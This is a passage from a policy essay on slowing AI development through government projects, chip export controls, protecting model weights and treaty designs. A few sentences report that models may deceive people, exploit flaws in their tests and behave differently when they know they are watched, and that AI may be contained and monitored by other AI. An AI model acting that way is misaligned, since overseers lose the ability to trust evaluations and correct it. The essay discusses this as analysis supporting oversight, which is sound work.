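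The project would also stop before and after the main stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model received access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint the developers would present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk was acceptably low. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

Staff would report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) rose by a set factor. The choice of factor would greatly affect how often they reported. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold rise. Over a 10,000-fold increase, those rules would trigger 13, 6 and 5 rounds of tests respectively.

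### A project run by several governments

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that are essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would ban any other training run above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved and supervised it. About 320,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could reach that threshold in three months.

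This is a plan to build AGI, and Forethought distinguishes it from a joint project limited to safety research. It could still gain time for alignment, because a developer with a monopoly can slow down without being overtaken. Forethought thinks even a few months' pause at the right stage could be hugely valuable. The table shows how Forethought compares the plan with the main alternatives.

| Alternative | What an international project does better | What it does worse |
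|---|---|---|
| American government project | Limits any one country's power, has more legitimacy, shares benefits and may have a larger lead | Decides more slowly and has more people who could leak secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Reduces racing and improves security | Centralises development |
| Project led by the United Nations | Is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and avoids deadlock in the Security Council | Has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

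A Forethought paper tentatively prefers the international project, but its author has since become more hesitant, partly because AI may improve itself less explosively than the author had expected, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. If those incentives are enough, a government would give up competition among companies to gain time it didn't need.

Under the proposal, a country outside the project could share in its profits, buy access to the models it released and trade in products developed with AI. In return, the country would have to show that it had not trained models above the limit without permission, and refrain from attacking members. If it broke these terms, it would lose all AI-related trade. China would have good reason to refuse, however, because it would have to give up independent frontier development while the United States held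 52 percent of the votes. Baruch had similarly asked the Soviet Union to surrender its mines while the United States kept its bombs.

### How a safety project could become a race

A state project might begin as alignment research and turn into an attempt to build the most powerful AI first, since the same chips, staff and secure buildings would suit either purpose. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and Hastings-Woodhouse expects the ultimate goal of any American project to be beating the country's adversaries. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The name "Manhattan Project" is awkward for a safety programme because the original project existed to build a weapon before an enemy did.

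Hammond wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies can afford, including some that may be dangerous. He argues that officials working in a sealed facility would learn about the dangers years before such models became commercial. If alignment proved hopeless, they would then have solid evidence for shutting development down. This argument works only if the facility can contain the model and the findings don't help others build it. The government would also have to act on bad news, which it might not want to do if it had spent billions on the project and feared a rival.

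An advantage of central control, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, is that no domestic competitor could profit from ignoring the project's limits. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually mean less danger, but if the remaining teams are hostile states, their greater enmity could cancel most of the benefit.

Outsiders could watch for several signs that a project had changed its purpose.

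| What to check | Consistent with gaining time | Suggests a race |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A published share goes to safety | The share falls whenever a rival releases a strong model |
| Training runs | Each has a stated safety question | Models grow whenever more chips arrive |
| Board decisions | The board sometimes refuses or delays | The board approves everything, or ministers weaken its standards |
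| Publication | Rivals promptly receive safety methods | Nearly all findings stay secret |
| Measure of success | Progress on alignment | Months ahead of China |

No single sign would prove much. A board might approve every run because every run was safe, and a genuine safety project would have to keep some findings secret, as the next section explains. Several signs together would be hard to explain away. The law that set up the project could require it to publish how it divides its compute and how the board votes, so that legislators and foreign governments would not have to rely on leaks.

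### Who would control the project

Even a project that never raced could give too much power to whoever ran it. A government with the only superintelligence might no longer need the consent of its voters or allies. Concentrated power is one of Forethought's main worries, and it prefers a coalition of democracies partly because each member would demand protection against the others. It also argues that a typical democratic leader is much less likely to want authoritarian power than one picked at random, so a group of them is safer than a single leader.

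The voting rules protect other countries less than they first seem to. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other founders 15 percent, and countries in good standing 10 percent, leaving 23 percent for later investors. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes. Companies can buy shares but get no votes with them. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone. Forethought's summary prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty omits that requirement. The draft also does not list starting a training run as a major decision, so the United States might be able to decide this with its simple majority unless the project's safety policy said otherwise.

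Physical safeguards could matter more than votes. Half the compute would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could disable the data centres. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such switches, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Hammond replies that private development also concentrates power, and that a government with its own AI would be a hedge against overly powerful companies. That is a fair argument for public computing capacity, but not for giving one institution a monopoly. Grants to outside researchers carry almost no danger of concentrating power, because the funder never controls a frontier model.

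### Deciding when to stop

Whatever form a government chooses, it can have an independent body measure whether alignment is on track, and it can state in advance what will happen if it isn't. AISI already does part of this. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. A stronger mandate would tie such a finding to a specific step, such as suspending larger training runs.

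Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that alignment is probably hard if models keep deceiving people and exploiting flaws in their tests, and that it may be easier if the remedies keep working as models grow. But *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher at OpenAI, argues that models are becoming too aware of being watched for such tests to reveal how they would behave unobserved. "Models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", it warns, so the test results could improve while the danger grew.

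This affects how a government should word the condition for stopping. A rule that halts development when tests find a dangerous capability fails if the model hides that capability. Governments can avoid relying on detection by halting development unless the developers can show that the model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends both rules, and adds that clear evidence that reliable tests will not be ready in time should also trigger a pause.

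Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the stricter rule is likely to require pauses, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A government under pressure might lower the standard instead of pausing. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. The law could require a supermajority of the board and a public explanation before anyone lowered the standard. Even then, a national project that paused alone would fall behind if the pause outlasted its lead.

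## Lengthening a lead by guarding secrets and restricting chips

A country that pauses AI development alone keeps its lead only until its nearest rival catches up, so a government that wants more time for alignment can try to slow that rival down. Rivals catch up partly through their own research, which needs chips, electricity and skilled people, and partly by copying. They can read published papers, hire people who know how the leader's models work, steal weights or research secrets, and use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

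Export controls on chips mainly slow a rival's own research. Good security protects weights and unpublished methods, but not what companies choose to publish. To limit distillation, companies have to spot customers who are collecting model answers on a large scale and close their accounts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Chinese developers stayed close to the American frontier for two years by using smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three.

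### How much of catching up is copying

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a rival that starts six months behind the leader and would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, the rival gets 81 percent of its progress from copying and the rest from its own work. Copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so the rival slows down as it gets closer. The table shows how much time the leader gains if a government weakens either source of progress, and the resulting probability of catastrophe from either country's AI.

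| Change | Catch-up time | Risk if the leader pauses for 12 months | Risk if it pauses for as long as it can stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Rival's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Rival's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Copying is half as fast | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

The risk is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by stopping the other's programme. Gan uses the cuts in research to represent chip controls and the cut in copying to represent better security, but does not ask what either would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

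Security's apparent advantage over chip controls in the table depends on the 81 percent figure, which comes from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lead and the catch-up time. In a simpler version of the model with the same catch-up time, copying supplies 94 percent of the rival's progress if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. The model also treats research and copying as separate, although a rival needs chips to run a stolen model or try out a stolen method. Chip controls therefore slow copying too, and probably gain more time than the table shows.

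### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first publicly available closed model that reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, makes a similar comparison with its own index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimate the gap in cyber skills. The article *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, eight of which are private so that developers cannot train on the questions.

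| What is compared | How far open models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cyber skills, two earlier 2026 models | 4 to 7 months, after 6 to 10 through most of 2025 | AISI |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
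| Private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The answer also depends on the date. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because nobody had released a better open model in between.

These figures compare open models with closed ones rather than one country with another, so none of them measures a national lead. By Raschka's method, even the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the leading closed models, which are also American. The figures also leave out models that laboratories have not released. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, OpenAI was describing its unreleased Astra model to the White House while the public used weaker ones. Chinese companies may be holding models back as well, so the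 real lead could be longer or shorter than the published gap.

A test score is also a poor guide to how widely a country can use a model. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Computing capacity matters a great deal for automated AI research, since a country that can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model can try far more ideas. A rival that keeps up largely by copying would also need longer than its present lag to overtake a leader that stopped.

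### Protecting weights and methods

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
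| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading cyber power's routine operation | A hundred experts, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading cyber power's top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that companies would need help from government security agencies to do so. Its advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled machines, giving fewer people access, and hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights.

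A model's size makes it harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If a research site limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to extract the whole model over the network, and the site's staff have a good chance of noticing. But a commercial service that sends a billion two-kilobyte answers a day sends out two terabytes, twice the size of the model. A government can therefore protect a model it keeps for research much better than a company can protect one it sells access to.

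Methods are harder to protect because an employee can remember an idea that halves the cost of training and take it to another company. Stricter vetting would reduce that risk, but Harris and Harris (2025) say in *America's Superintelligence Project* that a large share of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Excluding them would slow the leader's research, including its alignment research, and might send experts to the rival. In 1955 the United States deported the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to lead China's missile programme.

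Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. They also cite public cases, such as phishing attacks on OpenAI staff and a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, but the claim about weights rests on anonymous testimony. It is still plausible that China could wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy its work, sabotage what remained and finish first. The United States would then lose its lead just when the government meant to use it for a pause.

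According to Harris and Harris, a secure national project would need a new data centre, because builders cannot add the necessary protection to an existing one. American data centres contain Chinese components that could be used for surveillance or sabotage, and replacing those suppliers would take years. A government that waits for clear signs of superintelligence will therefore probably start too late. Harris and Harris also want the project to disrupt similar work by adversaries. Disruption could gain time, but China would have good reason to treat it as an attack and to distrust any later offer to slow down together.

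### What secrecy costs safety research

Security measures can slow the research they are supposed to protect. Outside researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally. If a company hides its model's reasoning to prevent distillation, it also hides the reasoning from people looking for signs of deception. Strict compartments inside a laboratory leave fewer employees able to notice a problem and discuss it. Secrecy can also keep a government ignorant of its own country's AI. Harris and Harris argue that Chinese intelligence may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does.

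AI executives disagree about how much to keep secret, according to Axios's summary of the positions they took in July 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders better tools, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said wide access protects against control by a handful of companies and governments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not a complete ban on open weights. Openness benefits alignment because anyone can study an open model, but a developer can't recall the weights if someone later finds a dangerous ability in them.

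For now, American open-weight releases probably do little to shorten the country's lead. The American model Ergo is about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Chinese developers have little to learn from it. This would change if an American company released the weights of a frontier model. Some advantages are also hard for rivals to copy, even from a public product. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

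A government could publish safety methods, keep the most valuable capability methods secret, and let vetted outside researchers work on the weights at secure sites. But many findings are useful for both safety and capability. A better way of understanding a model's errors may also show how to train a stronger model, and officials who fear a rival will tend to classify such results. A steady fall in the share of safety findings that a project publishes would suggest that this is happening.

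### The few companies that advanced chips depend on

Chips are easier to control than ideas because few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC prints the circuits of its most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. American and Japanese companies make many of the other essential chipmaking tools.

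A few governments can hold back a country's AI industry if they act together. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and produces fewer working chips. Restrictions on finished chips reduce a rival's compute within months, while restrictions on manufacturing tools take years to matter but determine how quickly the rival can replace the chips it can no longer buy.

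### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has tightened and loosened its controls several times since October 2022, as the table shows.

| Date | American decision | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of chips that exceed limits on both processing speed and connection speed, and of tools for making advanced chips | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, with slower connections |
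| October 2023 | Removes the connection-speed test and restricts those chips too | Nvidia sells the H20, with about 15% of the H100's processing speed but fast memory |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Chinese companies rely on stockpiles and try to make their own |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would limit sales to most of the world | Nvidia and several governments object, and a new administration withdraws the rule in May |
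| April to August 2025 | Stops H20 sales, then allows them for 15% of the revenue | China discourages its companies from buying |
| December 2025 | Announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200, for a 25% share | China continues to promote its own chips |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | |

A limit on one feature of a chip can leave another important feature unrestricted, as happened with the H20. The chip was slow at training but good at running finished models, because running them depends heavily on fast memory. It became more valuable than its processing speed suggested as developers began to use more compute to run models and to train them on the models' own attempts at problems.

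The Diffusion Rule was a response to chips reaching China through other countries. It would have given 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to American chips, put quotas on most other countries, and required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump's officials withdrew it two days before companies had to comply with most of its terms, saying that it would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. The officials did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that those companies were not allowed to buy.

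Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the latest US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to supply these chips for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China. They also need one to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless a US-based company will use them. The rule also makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it brings remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

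### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese production

Renting chips remotely seems to have been a bigger gap in the controls than smuggling them. A commentary in Fortune, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), says $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, that would be about 250,000 chips. Remote access gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and was on course to provide 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's estimate that rented chips, especially those in Malaysian data centres, supplied up to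 a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power.

A government can cut off access to rented chips, but smuggled chips stay in China. Enforcement has been slow even in a prominent case. The United States was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, the department's export-control bureau. The department restricted Megaspeed and six other firms on 23 November, after a public scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting the loopholes that China exploits, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*.

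Chinese manufacturers have not come close to filling the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei plans to pack more compute into each chip and connect many more chips into one system, but Somala and Bye think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. The centre has about 7 percent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

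The overall difference in compute is smaller because China imported many chips and not all American compute comes from Nvidia chips. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That ratio of about seven to one is close to Rhodium Group's estimate of six or seven to one for the compute available to each country's companies.

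Yet a large advantage in compute has produced a lead in ability of only a few months. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a country with a sixth of the compute does its own research about 41 percent as fast. Copying, more efficient methods and rented chips must have made up much of the difference. Nobody knows how far behind China would be today without US controls, so estimates of the delay they have caused are partly guesswork.

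Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under the new chip controls and campaign against distillation. That would be about three times the gap in general ability that Raschka measured, but less than the one to three years that Greenblatt expects a lead secured by the American government to provide.

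Gan's model suggests a smaller gain from restricting chips alone. If the remote-access rule removed a quarter of China's compute, China's own research would slow by 13 percent and its catch-up time would grow by less than a month. If stricter enforcement removed half, the slowdown would be 29 percent and the added time just under two months. The model probably underestimates these delays, because it assumes a rival can copy without chips. But the estimates are still a good reason not to rely on chip controls while leaving weights and methods poorly protected.

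### Do controls make China more self-reliant?

Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry and waste an opportunity to keep it dependent on American compute. Rhodium Group tests this argument by comparing two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies may rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States stops smuggling and uncontrolled renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives American compute as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese companies.

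| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

For any given rate of growth in Chinese production, the stricter policy leaves the United States further ahead. Huang argues that the policy itself changes the rate. If strict controls cause fast growth and looser ones would have kept it slow, the ratio in 2030 is five to one either way, and the United States has given up years of sales without gaining a lasting advantage. But it would still have had a much larger advantage in 2027. If automated AI research arrives before 2030, as many people at the leading companies expect, that earlier advantage matters more.

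There is also some evidence that looser controls would not stop China from building its own chip industry. Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a goal long before 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them. Rhodium Group describes the Chinese policy as an attempt to do without American chips to drive self-reliance. The controls have probably made self-sufficiency more urgent and brought Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. That strengthens Huang's argument against limits on finished chips, but not against limits on manufacturing tools, because China would find it much harder to expand production without those tools.

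Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and listens to different advisers at different times. This could be worse than either tested policy, because China would have strong reason to build its own chip industry and would still obtain a good deal of American compute. US policy since 2022 has looked much like this, with rules tightened one year and relaxed the next.

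### How a longer lead would be used

Chip controls give alignment more time only if the leader uses its lead to work on alignment. The American government usually justifies the controls as a way to win a race. In its statement on the new rule, BIS cites national security and American leadership but does not mention alignment. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Political Wire, observes that chips Chinese companies can no longer rent may go to American companies, which are struggling to build data centres at home. In that case the rule would slow China and speed up the United States, and superintelligence might arrive sooner. The American atomic monopoly is a discouraging precedent, because the United States used that time mostly to build more bombs.

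Some people want to use the lead differently. Anthropic favours strict controls partly because it thinks the United States can accept speed limits on its own frontier development only if China slows down too, according to Rhodium Group. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing AI development, Axios reports. Congress could link the two policies, for example by requiring American companies that take over the rented chips to devote a fixed share of them to safety research.

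How the leader slows down also matters. Gan considers a leader whose rival keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the combined danger from both countries from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and gives the rival time to build equally dangerous ones. If the leader instead gives 5 percent of its compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout, the combined danger falls to 41 percent. A government that has gained a few months should therefore not save all of them for the final stage unless it can also hold the rival back then.

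### Leverage for an agreement, or an obstacle to one

Export controls could help bring about an agreement by giving the United States something to offer. Chinese companies badly need compute, so Washington could promise more of it in return for inspections and limits on frontier development. China might also be more willing to accept a slowdown if it expected to lose a race. Controls that stop smuggling also leave fewer undeclared chips that either side could use for a covert project.

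Chip controls could equally make an agreement harder to reach. A policy meant to keep China behind gives its leaders reason to suspect that a proposed slowdown has the same purpose. It also encourages China to build chip factories that foreign suppliers can't monitor or cut off, so other countries lose track of how many chips it has. In 2024 China suspended arms-control talks in response to American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could respond to chip controls in the same way.

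Recent events give each view a little support. BIS issued the remote-access rule days before President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. The two leaders still met and agreed that people should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The new controls evidently did not prevent all cooperation. But neither government has explained how the pledge will work, and they give up far less by making it than they would by limiting frontier AI.

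Chip controls are useful in a negotiation only if China believes that the United States would lift them and keep them lifted. China has reason to doubt this, because the United States left the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it, and American chip policy has changed direction several times in four years. China would therefore want concessions that Washington could not easily reverse, such as chips installed in its own data centres. The United States would prefer to rent compute to China through American cloud companies, because it could monitor how much Chinese customers used and cut them off after a violation.

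Washington's bargaining position may also weaken with time. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict controls and fast-growing Chinese production, the United States has twelve times as much compute as China in 2027 but only five times as much in 2030. As China builds more chip factories, American negotiators have less to offer. If Washington wants to trade chip access for a slowdown, it will probably get better terms in the next year or two than at the end of the decade.

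## Writing the terms of an agreement to slow development

Governments that agree to slow AI development have to write down what they will limit, how strictly, and when the limits will end. Two proposals specify most of these terms. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty of fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as alignment takes. In a 2026 conference paper, Scher and colleagues make the same case without the articles. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommended plan, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

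### What to limit, and at what level

Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute, because a developer can work out in advance how much a training run will use. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
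| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, apart from authorised exceptions such as self-driving cars and medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. The joint AGI project that Forethought proposed would ban outside training runs only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times more than 10²⁴. The rule on further training deals with models whose weights are already public. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they can stop anyone from using a large data centre to make them much stronger.

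A limit on chips supports the limit on training. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Running at half their peak speed, these chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of under 100 chips would already be hard to find.

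Better methods can produce more capable AI with the same compute, so the draft also bans research on major improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and better AI chips or ways to make them. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

Plan A begins similarly. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the two governments stop all compute-intensive AI research for about six months in 2029. They take joint control of the chip supply by telling chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and move existing chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability. According to Astral Codex Ten, both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount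 until they pause in the mid-2030s with AI that matches the most brilliant people. During the pause, these systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres, where AI from other companies and countries monitors them.

A capability ceiling limits the source of the danger directly, whereas a FLOP limit uses the size of a training run as a rough guide to it. But officials can check the size of a run before it starts, while they can only estimate capability by testing the model, and models increasingly recognise tests. Plan A partly makes up for this by raising the ceiling in steps and relying on containment if a test is wrong. According to Plan A, containment would work for AI at top human level but not for superintelligence, so a large testing error near top human level could still be disastrous.

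### Who joins, who decides and what members receive

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Other countries could join the treaty without a seat on the council. Members could own large chip clusters, buy AI chips and keep running existing models. They would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking tools to non-members, but non-members could still rent monitored chips remotely. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could not easily sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

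Access to chips is a strong incentive for the many countries that import them, but a much weaker one for the United States and China, which would gain mainly protection from each other's AI and from their own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead under the treaty.

Plan A offers members more, because it lets companies keep training and selling AI below the ceiling and lets people everywhere use it. Countries other than the United States and China have little say over the rules, but they receive data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI creates. The scenario also confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor. Astral Codex Ten explains why with an example in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. The American economy would pull ahead ninefold in ten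 years, and the United States could then crush China.

Forethought reports that under Plan A the American share of compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent and the rest of the world's from 12 to 45 percent. China would also get to read American research. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would refuse the concessions that make the deal attractive to Beijing. Total compute grows roughly ten-thousandfold in the scenario, so the United States would still have more than 4,000 times as much as before. That growth answers a worry about American prosperity but not Friedman's objection, which is about relative power.

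Plan A is also vague about how the two governments would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains "only half of a deal", because it explains how each side would see the other's computing but not how they would decide what to forbid. *Total research transparency would be nice* presents publishing research as the main way to settle the rules. The governments would see everything, discuss whatever they disliked and perhaps agree to ban it. This suggests that a method stays legal until both sides object to it. In the MIRI draft, larger training runs may use only methods already on the approved list, so a new method stays illegal in those runs if the parties disagree about it. Plan A could apply the same default to the ceiling, which would stay in place until both governments agreed to raise it.

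### When the limits end

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits: alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious, globally monitored project exists to develop superintelligence. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions would need much more detail before anyone could tell whether they had been met. Because changes to the treaty need the council's consent, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place.

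A member could leave after giving a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for this requirement. A government leaving in order to race would have strong reasons to refuse, so the clause matters mainly because it would justify the other members in acting against that government.

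Plan A lifts its limits in two steps. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI is fully aligned, they give it final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected and other human leaders keep making ordinary policy. The AI then builds superintelligence once it has stronger proof that this is safe. In the scenario this happens soon afterwards, but Astral Codex Ten would accept a delay until 2100 if the aligned AI advised it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the handover as by far the most speculative part of the plan. The condition for the handover is also very demanding, since a mistake about alignment at that point would give a misaligned system control of nuclear weapons.

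The timetables differ because the two groups fear different failures. Plan A says that a complete halt might well collapse within about a decade into another dangerous race, so it aims to have strong AI working on alignment well before then. Hidden chips become more dangerous with time, and improvements in chips and methods may eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment that any university could own, which inspectors could not fully track down.

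Scher and colleagues doubt that people can rely on AI to do alignment research. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough, and they note that leaders can shorten a long halt if alignment turns out to be easy. This is a good argument for having no expiry date, since leaders would find it much harder to extend a short halt once their companies had prepared to resume. But it gives no reason to expect a long halt to last, and Scher and colleagues admit that theirs might not.

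A government that is unsure about both questions can put off choosing between the two proposals, because both begin by registering chips and stopping large training runs. It has to choose only when training could resume, and by then each government will know more about how well the other is complying.

### Plan S, chip limits and narrower deals

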